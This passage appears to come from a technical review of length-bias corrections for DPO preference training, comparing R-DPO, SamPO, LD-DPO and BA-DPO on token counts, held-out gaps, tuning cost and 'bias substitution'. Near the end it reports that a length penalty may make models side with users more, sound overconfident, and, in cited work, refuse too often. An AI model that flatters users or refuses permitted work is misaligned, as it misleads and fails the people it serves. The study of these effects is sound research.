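LD-DPO does best because it raises the good answer in the first half more than the padding in the second. At ω = 0 the first half gets 0.05 and the padding gets nothing, and at ω = 0.5 the padding gets 0.025. DPO raises both halves equally. R-DPO also raises them equally, but at 0.038, so it learns the good answer more slowly than DPO and still doesn't separate it from the padding. SamPO raises both at 0.025 on average.

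But LD-DPO gives this pair the same coefficients as the one with the decisive step at the end, because the token counts are the same. An ω that suits one pair is therefore wrong for the other. Lowering ω assumes that tails contain mostly padding. Liu and colleagues got their best results with values between 0 and 1, which suggests that UltraFeedback's tails contain both padding and useful content.

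When the padded response is the rejected one, all the losses lower the probability of the padding, R-DPO most strongly. LD-DPO at ω = 0 excludes nearly all of the padding but still trains on the end token of the shorter response.

### A question that needs a long answer

Some questions need 200 tokens, such as a request for every step of a procedure. Suppose the rejected answer has the first 99 tokens of the chosen one, word for word, and then an end token. The model should learn to keep going and write the rest. The identical opening gets a push from both responses, so its net coefficient at the first step depends on how each loss weights them:

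| Loss | Identical opening | End token of the short answer | Rest of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| R-DPO, λ = 0.005 | 0 | −0.038 | +0.038 |
| LD-DPO, ω = 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| LD-DPO, ω = 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| SamPO, expected | −0.025 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| Averaging, β = 5 | −0.0125 | −0.025 | +0.0125 |

(LD-DPO gives the first token after the opening +0.05 at any ω, because it is still within the shared length.)

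DPO trains the model to continue past the shared opening as the longer answer does, which is exactly the right lesson. R-DPO does the same more slowly. LD-DPO at ω = 0 trains the model not to stop there but hardly trains it on what to write next. SamPO and averaging mistakenly make the opening less probable, even though it can't explain why one answer won. This happens because they count the opening in full for the shorter answer but at half weight for the longer one. If the shorter answer had won, they would make the opening more probable. The effect is weaker when two answers share only some of their wording, but solutions to the same problem often begin alike.

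R-DPO's problem appears with longer answers and less consistent judges. The penalized objective favors a complete answer only if its reward exceeds the incomplete answer's by λ for every extra token, a total of 0.5 in this example. At a gap of exactly 0.5, judges would choose the complete answer 62% of the time. With 400 extra tokens, that threshold rises to 88%. The penalty per token is the same whether the question needs one sentence or a full page.

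If the second half of the long answer were padding that the judge happened to like, every number in the table would be the same. DPO would then learn the padding fastest, and LD-DPO at ω = 0 would learn almost none of it. The losses depend only on token counts, positions, probabilities and labels, which don't distinguish a necessary second half from padding.

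## How much added length each method removes, and at what tuning cost

According to their formulas, R-DPO should penalize length even when the labels are neutral, while SamPO should only equalize token counts. Results from trained models mostly agree. R-DPO and LD-DPO usually removed at least all the length that DPO added, and BA-DPO removed about half. SamPO typically removed about a third on UltraFeedback, but on MultiPref its answers were longer than DPO's. Some methods got much more tuning than others, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

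### Token counts side by side

Three papers each measured the reference model, DPO and several corrections on one set of prompts. Lu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback for three epochs and Liu and colleagues for one, and both measured answers on AlpacaEval 2. Ferrara and colleagues trained on MultiPref for 1,000 steps and used 300 held-out prompts from that dataset. All three set β to 0.1 for the methods in the table. The table shows average tokens per answer, with the share of added length removed in parentheses.

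| Training data | Model | Reference | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 3 epochs | Tulu2-13B-SFT | 262 | 372 | 250 (111%) | 339 (30%) | | DPO-SANorm: 283 (81%) |
| UltraFeedback, 3 epochs | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 | | |
| UltraFeedback, 1 epoch | Llama2-13B base | 220 | 266 | 198 (148%) | 259 (15%) | 208 (126%) | |
| UltraFeedback, 1 epoch | Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 461 (74%) | 484 (9%) | 449 (109%) | |
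| UltraFeedback, 1 epoch | Llama3-8B base | 167 | 235 | 155 (118%) | 200 (51%) | 144 (134%) | |
| UltraFeedback, 1 epoch | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 (112%) | 368 (37%) | 308 (127%) | |
| UltraFeedback, 1 epoch | Qwen2-7B base | 173 | 204 | 168 (116%) | 187 (55%) | 155 (158%) | |
| UltraFeedback, 1 epoch | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 (113%) | 399 (59%) | 356 (127%) | |
| MultiPref | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 289 | 385 | 311 (77%) | 421 (−38%) | | BA-DPO: 341 (45%) |
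| MultiPref | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 310 | 378 | 317 (89%) | 383 (−7%) | | BA-DPO: 344 (50%) |

The MultiPref figures are averages over three training runs, and the rest come from single runs. The BA-DPO figures are for the pooled version. The version with a shared mean and a deviation for each annotator removed 51% and 46% of the added length. BA-DPO also removed about half of the added length with Mistral-7B, but the pooled version's 95% interval there was ±29 percentage points.

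In the seven UltraFeedback settings where DPO clearly lengthened answers, R-DPO removed a median of 113% of the added length and SamPO removed 37%. LD-DPO removed a median of 127% over its six settings. Its answers were only 9 to 13 tokens shorter than R-DPO's in five of those settings, and 10 tokens longer in the sixth. Lu and colleagues saw differences of up to 6 tokens just from changing the random seed of Iterative SamPO, so a lead of this size in one setting is weak evidence that LD-DPO removes more length than R-DPO, though a lead in five of six is slightly stronger evidence.

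A high share removed can also mean that the model simply learned less. The Tulu2 test included three methods that weren't designed to control length:

- TDPO, which adds a per-token constraint toward the reference model, averaged 290 tokens and removed 75%.
- A hybrid of DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses averaged 308 tokens and removed 58%.
- BCO, which is meant to reduce noise from the preference pairs, averaged 316 tokens and removed 51%.

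All three removed more of the added length than SamPO did. But TDPO's length-controlled win rate was only 11.5%, compared with 10.0% for the reference model and 15.0% for DPO. Its answers probably stayed short largely because training changed the model less.

### Averaging on the model's own answers

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, tested averaging separately from other changes to the loss. Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair. After three epochs of DPO, the average length on AlpacaEval 2 was 2,169. Averaging the log-ratios over tokens cut it to 1,942, with β as the only setting that Zhao and colleagues retuned. (The unit is probably characters, since 2,169 tokens would be at least five times what the other tests found for this model.)

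Although the answers were shorter, the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, and the raw win rate stayed at about 42%. Zhao and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing averaging from a loss that combined it with other improvements. The average length rose from 1,878 to 2,108 characters, so averaging shortened answers by about 230 characters in both experiments.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* reports a starting length of 1,971 for the same model on the same benchmark. If that starting length applies here, DPO added 198 and averaging removed 115% of the increase. This estimate could be well off, because the two papers may have sampled answers differently.

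### Why some of the results conflict

Lu and colleagues call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", which makes their results easy to misread because other papers use nearly the same name for a different loss, DPO with averaged log-ratios. Lu and colleagues must mean R-DPO, since they credit the method to Park and colleagues and list a coefficient of 0.01 for it.

**HH-RLHF.** Their test of Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF is almost useless for comparing the lengths of DPO and R-DPO answers, because they stopped all answers at 256 tokens. The averages were 250 tokens for DPO, 246 for R-DPO and 113 for SamPO. An average of 250 means that nearly every DPO answer reached the cap. If the answers that ended by themselves averaged 128 tokens, they made up less than 5% of the total. R-DPO could have halved the true length with little effect on these averages. SamPO's answers really were much shorter than both.

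Lu and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which often makes small models repeat themselves, so some of the capped answers may have been repeated text rather than long answers. Lu and colleagues also report the same figure, 246.28 tokens, for both R-DPO and TDPO, so one of the two may be a copying error.

Ferrara and colleagues also used a cap, in their case 512 tokens. It matters less because their average answer lengths are well below it, but it probably cut off some of the longest answers from DPO and SamPO, so the true differences in length may be larger than those in the table.

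On TL;DR, the cap wasn't a problem. DPO summaries averaged 54 tokens, R-DPO's 47 and SamPO's 70. Lu and colleagues don't report the reference model's length, but it was trained on the chosen summaries, which average 38 tokens. If it wrote summaries of about that length, DPO added 16 tokens, R-DPO removed about 40% of that increase, and SamPO added twice as many tokens as DPO.

SamPO therefore shortened answers on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, where the labels favor length only slightly, but lengthened them on TL;DR and MultiPref, where the labels favor it more. We would expect this if SamPO removes the length that comes from unequal token counts but not the length that comes from the labels. It may even increase the latter, because it moves the model further from the reference at the same β. But four datasets with three different values of β are not enough to establish this.

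DPO added one token to Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers in Lu and colleagues' test and 67 in Liu and colleagues' test. Before any preference training, the model's answers to the same 805 instructions already differed in length, at 421 tokens in the first test and 326 in the second. That 95-token difference is larger than anything DPO added to this model, so prompt format or sampling settings must matter a lot, and comparing token counts across papers is unsafe. The amount of training probably isn't the main reason the results conflict, since the two runs had about 1,400 and 1,900 steps at similar learning rates.

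Liu and colleagues ran R-DPO with λ = 0.05, more than twice the 0.02 that made answers collapse on MultiPref, yet their answers were within 22 tokens of the reference model's in all six settings. With a penalty this strong, the models should have learned almost entirely from short winners. Shorter training doesn't explain why the answers didn't collapse, because these runs had nearly twice as many steps as the MultiPref run, at the same learning rate.

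The larger models may be more robust, or the code may have multiplied the length term by β along with the log-ratios. The effective λ would then be 0.005, which removed 77% and 89% of the added length on MultiPref. The same mistake would explain why λ = 0.05 had so little effect in Park and colleagues' test with Phi-2. This is a guess, but it's worth checking where the code applies β before copying a published λ.

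### The held-out gap

Ferrara and colleagues point out that token counts show how far a model has moved, not whether it stopped in the right place. They therefore also measured how much the model's implicit reward depends on length. They took votes that the model hadn't trained on and checked how often the implicit reward ranked the annotator's choice first. The held-out gap is a difference between two accuracies:

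$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{one response} \,\geq\, 1.5\times \text{ as many words}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{closer in length}}$$

A model that has learned the annotators' preference for long responses predicts their votes better when the lengths differ, so its gap is positive.

| Method | Gap, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Gap, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 0.088 | 0.061 |
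| BA-DPO (pooled) | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO, λ = 0.005 | −0.040 | −0.038 |

R-DPO's negative gap means that its implicit reward predicts votes *worse* when the lengths differ. An earlier set of runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model shows why. When one response was clearly longer, DPO matched 64.0% of votes, BA-DPO 52.6% and R-DPO 46.9%. Annotators chose the longer response in about 73% of these judgments. A model that sided with the longer response a share $q$ of the time, regardless of quality, would match them with probability

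$$0.73\,q + 0.27\,(1-q) = 0.27 + 0.46\,q$$

On this estimate, DPO favored the longer response 80% of the time, BA-DPO 56% and R-DPO 43%. R-DPO turned a strong preference for long responses into a mild preference for short ones, so Ferrara and colleagues say it inverts the bias instead of removing it.

When the two responses were closer in length, all three methods matched only about 52% of votes. Annotators disagree too often for a perfect score to be possible, but 52% is still barely better than guessing. Most of what DPO taught this small model about the annotators' votes seems to have been their preference for longer responses.

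Even an unbiased model might have a positive gap, because responses that differ a lot in length may also differ more in quality. If so, the right target is above zero, and R-DPO's negative gap is even further from it.

SamPO had a smaller gap than DPO but produced longer answers. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, not on how much higher it is. SamPO also moved the model further from the reference, so a weaker preference for longer responses could still have had a larger effect on its answers.

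R-DPO shows the opposite mismatch. Its implicit reward tended to favor short responses, yet its answers were longer than the reference model's, by 22 tokens for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one. This is probably because, at λ = 0.005, the penalty outweighs the annotators' preference only when the length gap exceeds about 200 tokens. In about two-thirds of the judgments with a clear length difference, one response is at least twice as long as the other, so with answers of around 300 tokens, many of those gaps would exceed 200 tokens.

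The inversion also depends on the choice of λ. If the gap falls linearly between λ = 0 (plain DPO) and λ = 0.005, it reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.004 for both models. At that value, R-DPO would remove about 58% of the added length for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one, close to BA-DPO's results. So I suspect most of the difference between the two methods in this test comes from the strength of the correction. BA-DPO's practical advantage is that it found a reasonable strength without a search.

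### What the shorter answers cost

R-DPO's shorter answers sometimes scored worse than DPO's. With Tulu2, its answers were 122 tokens shorter, and its length-controlled win rate was 13.4%, compared with 15.0% for DPO and 10.0% for the reference model. R-DPO therefore lost about a third of DPO's gain over the reference model, though part of that loss may come from the metric, which probably still scores short answers somewhat too low.

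In Liu and colleagues' test, R-DPO lowered scores mainly in the base models. It scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than DPO on MT-Bench for all three, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower for two of them. For the three chat models, that win rate was 0.8 to 3.2 points higher than DPO's. LD-DPO beat DPO on both benchmarks in all six settings, with AlpacaEval 2 answers about as short as R-DPO's, so short answers don't have to score worse. R-DPO's penalty was probably too strong for the base models, and a smaller λ might have avoided most of the loss.

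The MultiPref test can't establish how much quality is lost by shortening answers. Ferrara and colleagues scored answers with a reward model, which gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 6.5 after DPO, 6.1 after BA-DPO and 5.7 after R-DPO. SamPO, with the longest answers, got the highest score, 6.7, and the reference model, with the shortest, got the lowest, 4.9. The lower scores could reflect worse answers or just the reward model's bias toward longer ones. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the score differences between R-DPO, BA-DPO and DPO were within the spread between runs.

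### Unequal tuning

Liu and colleagues tried ten values of ω for LD-DPO, from 0.1 to 1.0, but only one λ for R-DPO. They also used a different best ω for each model. Picking the best of several runs flatters a method even when all the settings are equally good. Lu and colleagues' three seeds for Iterative SamPO had length-controlled win rates with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With that much noise, the best of nine equally good settings would beat their average by about 0.9 points. (The tenth value, ω = 1, is plain DPO.)

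LD-DPO's lead over the best of R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO ranged from 0.1 to 2.9 points, and was above 1.5 points in five of the six settings. Selection could explain the smallest lead but probably not the others. The bigger problem is that the comparison didn't try a smaller λ for R-DPO, even though R-DPO overshot the reference length in five settings.

The other tests also tuned the methods unevenly. Lu and colleagues tested R-DPO with one λ, 0.01, and SamPO with one β in the main comparison, although they later tried five values of β for SamPO. Ferrara and colleagues used two values of λ for R-DPO and one β for SamPO, and didn't test LD-DPO. Lowering β shortened SamPO's answers in Lu and colleagues' test with Llama3-8B-Instruct. On MultiPref it could lengthen them, because a smaller β also lets the model learn more of the annotators' preference for longer answers.

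DPO needs tuning too. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tuned every method it compared, including DPO, on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B models. R-DPO's best length-controlled win rate was 0.2 to 0.4 points below DPO's in three of four settings and 2.7 points above it in the fourth. In Liu and colleagues' test, which used β = 0.1 for both methods, R-DPO was ahead in four of six settings, but some of that advantage may come from the untuned DPO baseline. But Jang and colleagues report the settings with the best scores, which may not be the ones that control length best.

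| Method | Added coefficients | Values tried | Known failures | Extra compute per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | λ | 0.01 and 0.05 on UltraFeedback (one per paper); 0.005 and 0.02 on MultiPref | Answers collapse at λ = 0.02 on MultiPref | Almost none |
| SamPO | None | Five values of β, from 0.01 to 0.5 | Longer answers than DPO on MultiPref at β = 0.1 | Small |
| Averaged DPO | None, but β needs a new scale | β retuned | Almost no constraint toward the reference at β = 0.1 | Almost none |
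| LD-DPO | ω | Ten, from 0.1 to 1.0, all at β = 0.1 | Scores fall as ω approaches 0 | Almost none |
| BA-DPO | Length threshold; learning rate for the bias | One of each | Only 17% removed when each annotator has a separate bias and nothing is shared | Almost none |
| SimPO | γ | 18 combinations of β and γ | Collapse after three epochs at β = 0.1 | Faster than DPO, with no reference model |

(The entries for R-DPO, LD-DPO, BA-DPO and averaging in the last column follow from their formulas, which add only simple arithmetic to numbers that DPO already computes. Lu and colleagues report that SamPO's sampling makes training slightly slower.)

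Tuning time depends mainly on the number of runs. Jang and colleagues needed 2 hours on 16 A100 GPUs for each DPO run with an 8-billion-parameter model, so trying three values of β took 6 hours. Each SimPO run took 1.5 hours, but trying 18 combinations of settings took 27 hours. If R-DPO and LD-DPO runs take as long as DPO runs, R-DPO would need 18 hours to try three values of λ at each of three values of β, and LD-DPO would need 60 hours to try ten values of ω at each β. SamPO would need only slightly more than DPO's 6 hours, since β is its only coefficient.

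BA-DPO could need even less tuning if its defaults carry over to new data. Ferrara and colleagues used the same threshold, β and bias learning rate for all three models on MultiPref. They had to calibrate the learning rate for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, because the correction worked less well when the model learned too fast. For any new model, they recommend checking that DPO with LoRA shifts behavior as much as full fine-tuning does, which adds at least two runs.

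## What remains after length is corrected

Even when a length correction shortens a model's answers, the model's implicit reward may still depend on length, and the model may have moved toward another habit that judges like, such as heavy formatting or a confident tone. There is much less evidence on either problem than on token counts, and the best experiment on the shift to other habits didn't use DPO.

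### Length in the rewards of penalized models

Park and colleagues regressed implicit reward on length. On the models' own answers at β = 0.1, length explained 30–46% of the variance with or without a penalty, so the penalty lowered R² by at most 16 percentage points, even though it made the answers much shorter. On the dataset's responses, a strong penalty made the correlation between implicit reward and length negative.

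Lamparth and colleagues give a lower range for the same experiments, 19–37% in 11 of 12 penalized settings. The original range covers only β = 0.1 but includes the unpenalized models. The 12 settings are probably two datasets, each with three values of β and two penalty strengths. If so, the two ranges are compatible: penalized models at β = 0.1 would fall between 30% and 37%, except perhaps in the twelfth setting, and the figures below 30% would come from β = 0.05 or 0.5.

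Neither range shows that the penalized models still prefer long answers. The regression pools answers to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers than others. Suppose one prompt gets answers of 40 and 60 tokens with implicit rewards of 0.15 and 0.05, and another gets answers of 140 and 160 tokens with rewards of 0.35 and 0.25. For each prompt, the longer answer has the lower reward, which is the effect a penalty of 0.005 per token would have. But across all four answers, reward rises with length, and length explains 62% of the variance. The second prompt's rewards are higher because the log-ratio of a model's own answers tends to grow as tokens are added.

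Pooling answers across prompts can also hide a length effect. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that subtracts the overall length trend from a reward model's scores. On AlpacaEval, the correction cut the size of the pooled correlation between reward and length, averaged over five reward models, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, one model's correlation went from +0.07 to −0.14, so the correction replaced a weak preference for long answers with a stronger one for short answers. A better test of R-DPO would sample several answers to each prompt and run the regression within prompts.

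### Markdown on MultiPref

MultiPref's annotators also like Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. Ferrara and colleagues count a response as formatted if it contains any Markdown, and found that neither R-DPO nor SamPO corrects this preference. This is expected, because both losses are identical to DPO's when two responses are equally long, even if only one of them has Markdown.

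More surprisingly, R-DPO at λ = 0.02 raised the share of formatted answers to 0.70, above DPO's, even though answers shrank to 138 tokens at that setting. Shorter answers have less room for Markdown, so one would expect the share to fall.

One possible reason is that a penalty this strong trains the model almost entirely on pairs in which the shorter response won. A short response that wins despite its length probably has something else that annotators like. For example, suppose being longer adds 0.99 to a response's log-odds of winning, and having Markdown adds 0.5. If only one response in each pair has Markdown, and it is equally often the longer and the shorter one, the response with Markdown wins 60% of all pairs but 67% of the pairs that the shorter response won.

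This explanation depends on how length and formatting are correlated in the data. If the longer response were the formatted one in 70% of these pairs, the formatted response would be the winner in only 47% of the judgments that favor the shorter response, and the same penalty would teach the model to avoid Markdown. Counting how often the longer response is the formatted one in MultiPref would be an easy check.

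The rise may also be noise. R-DPO at λ = 0.02 was run only once, and plain DPO's shift in Markdown use was smaller than its 95% interval over three runs. If DPO barely changed the rate, there was little for R-DPO or SamPO to correct. A model whose answers have fallen to half their normal length may also be weak evidence about the effects of milder penalties.

Ferrara and colleagues' test with signed answers gives clearer evidence that correcting one bias leaves others in place. The name signed to each answer suggests both a gender and a race, and the simulated annotators on average had a preference about each. When BA-DPO corrected for only one attribute, the model learned the preference about the other and kept part of the preference being corrected.

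### How a length penalty can change other features

Lamparth and colleagues call the more worrying possibility *bias substitution*: a correction for one bias redirects optimization toward another feature that the reward also favors. The optimal policy shows how a length penalty can affect a feature it never mentions. By the same first-order argument that linked the length gap in the data to added length, a small penalty changes the average of any feature $f$ of the answers by about

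$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(|y|, f\big)$$

where the covariance is over the model's own answers to a prompt. Features that are more common in short answers become more common, and those that are more common in long answers become rarer.

Hedging is a likely example. Caveats add words, so a model trained to be brief may drop them and sound more certain. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so training gives the model no incentive to restore the caveats. Flattery may be another example. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore make a model more likely to side with the user.

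The covariance between features matters in the trained model's outputs, but researchers often check corrections on a fixed set of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. Features that are unrelated in that set may be strongly related in the model's outputs.

### Why scores on fixed responses can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution, even one that uses the true reward, can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection. The proof is an example with three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is their sum, but only quality matters. The correction removes length from the learned reward. In the audit data, the features are independent and each has a variance of 1.

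The example then uses four reference models. They differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their outputs. After training to the optimum, the correction has changed average confidence and quality as follows, in units of 1/β:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
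| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The 0.1 can be any positive number below 0.5.) All four rows have the same audit data, learned reward and correction, so any score computed from them is also the same. The outcomes still range from a clear gain in quality to a clear loss.

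Calling the third row substitution is odd because confidence falls, but Lamparth and colleagues' definition covers any change in another irrelevant feature, in either direction, if quality doesn't improve. The odd label doesn't weaken the theorem, because changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise and leaves the quality column unchanged.

The theorem relies on the audit responses not coming from the reference model. If they do come from it and β is known, one can reweight them to estimate what the trained model will do. That estimate is unreliable when training favors answers that the reference model rarely produces. It isn't available for the usual DPO datasets, because their responses mostly come from other models.

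The held-out gap on MultiPref is computed from recorded responses, not from a model's own answers. Token counts and length-controlled win rates are computed from a model's own answers, but they don't show whether confidence, flattery or formatting has changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, including the R-DPO paper, and found that none reports enough to establish a clean success.

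### The experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution with reinforcement learning, not DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback for 600 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers. They subtracted λ from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer, set λ to 0, 4 or 8, and trained with four random seeds at each value.

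The models were then tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where a model answers trivia questions in its own words and states how likely each answer is to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
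| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also got many more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence where they started, so the penalty caused both changes. At λ = 8, the changes in length, trivia accuracy and confidence are statistically significant, but the change in MMLU is not. Most of the changes at λ = 4 could be noise. In a separate test, the penalty had no consistent effect on how often the model changed its answer when a user questioned it.

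The evidence for the accuracy loss is stronger than the evidence that confidence replaced length in the reward. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19 as λ rose from 0 to 8, but 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues expect that the reward had come to depend more on confidence, because reward models tend to penalize hedging, but they didn't test this. Without that test, the results could also be mainly overcorrection with a small side effect.

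The cause of the accuracy loss is unclear too. Trivia answers are only a few words long, so a shorter limit on explanations shouldn't matter much. The penalized models may have declined to answer more often, which Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure. They consider this unlikely, and rising confidence is evidence against it. However, they cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who found too many refusals in models trained with the same kind of penalty.

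The damage also varied a lot between runs. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. These results come from one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded all the trivia answers.

### What carries over to DPO

In an appendix, Lamparth and colleagues extend their framework to implicit rewards. Any model is the exact optimum of its own implicit reward, so the implicit reward can replace the learned reward. The theorem then holds for a correction subtracted from the implicit reward after training.

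R-DPO and SamPO instead change the loss and train a new model, so the proof doesn't cover them, though Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion. There is good reason to agree about R-DPO. At its optimum, the loss gives the same policy as subtracting λ per token from plain DPO's implicit reward, so the example with four reference models applies directly if λ exactly cancels the reward for length. Real runs stop well before the optimum, however. SamPO has no such equivalence, because the score it gives a response depends on which response it is paired with.

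The positive half of their result also applies here in full. We can tell which outcome occurred if we know how the corrected model's answers differ from the plain DPO model's in true quality and in the irrelevant features, whatever loss was used to train the corrected model.

The experiment applies less directly to DPO. In GRPO, the reward model keeps scoring new answers, so it can reward a confident tone as soon as the policy starts to use one. DPO trains on fixed pairs and has no such feedback. A length penalty can still change stated confidence, because confidence correlates with length, but nobody has measured stated confidence in models trained with R-DPO, SamPO or LD-DPO.

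### What to measure

Lamparth and colleagues' main recommendation is to compare the models' own answers with and without the correction. For a length correction in DPO, their advice amounts to the following:

- Measure quality with a judge or test that is independent of the reward used in training.
- Track features that the correction doesn't target, at least confidence and sycophancy, and preferably hedging and formatting too.
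- Repeat the comparison with at least two reference models from different families, since the theorem shows that the reference model alone can change the outcome.
- If quality falls, try weaker corrections. If one of them beats plain DPO, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something useful along with the bias.

The first two need no extra training, because any test of a length correction already produces both models.

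Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a change as zero if it is within its sampling error, so a small, noisy study can easily find no side effects. By that rule, DPO's shift in Markdown use on MultiPref counts as no change. The rule can't be applied to the single R-DPO run at λ = 0.02, which has no sampling error to compare with. Even a precise study can rule out substitution only for the features it measured.
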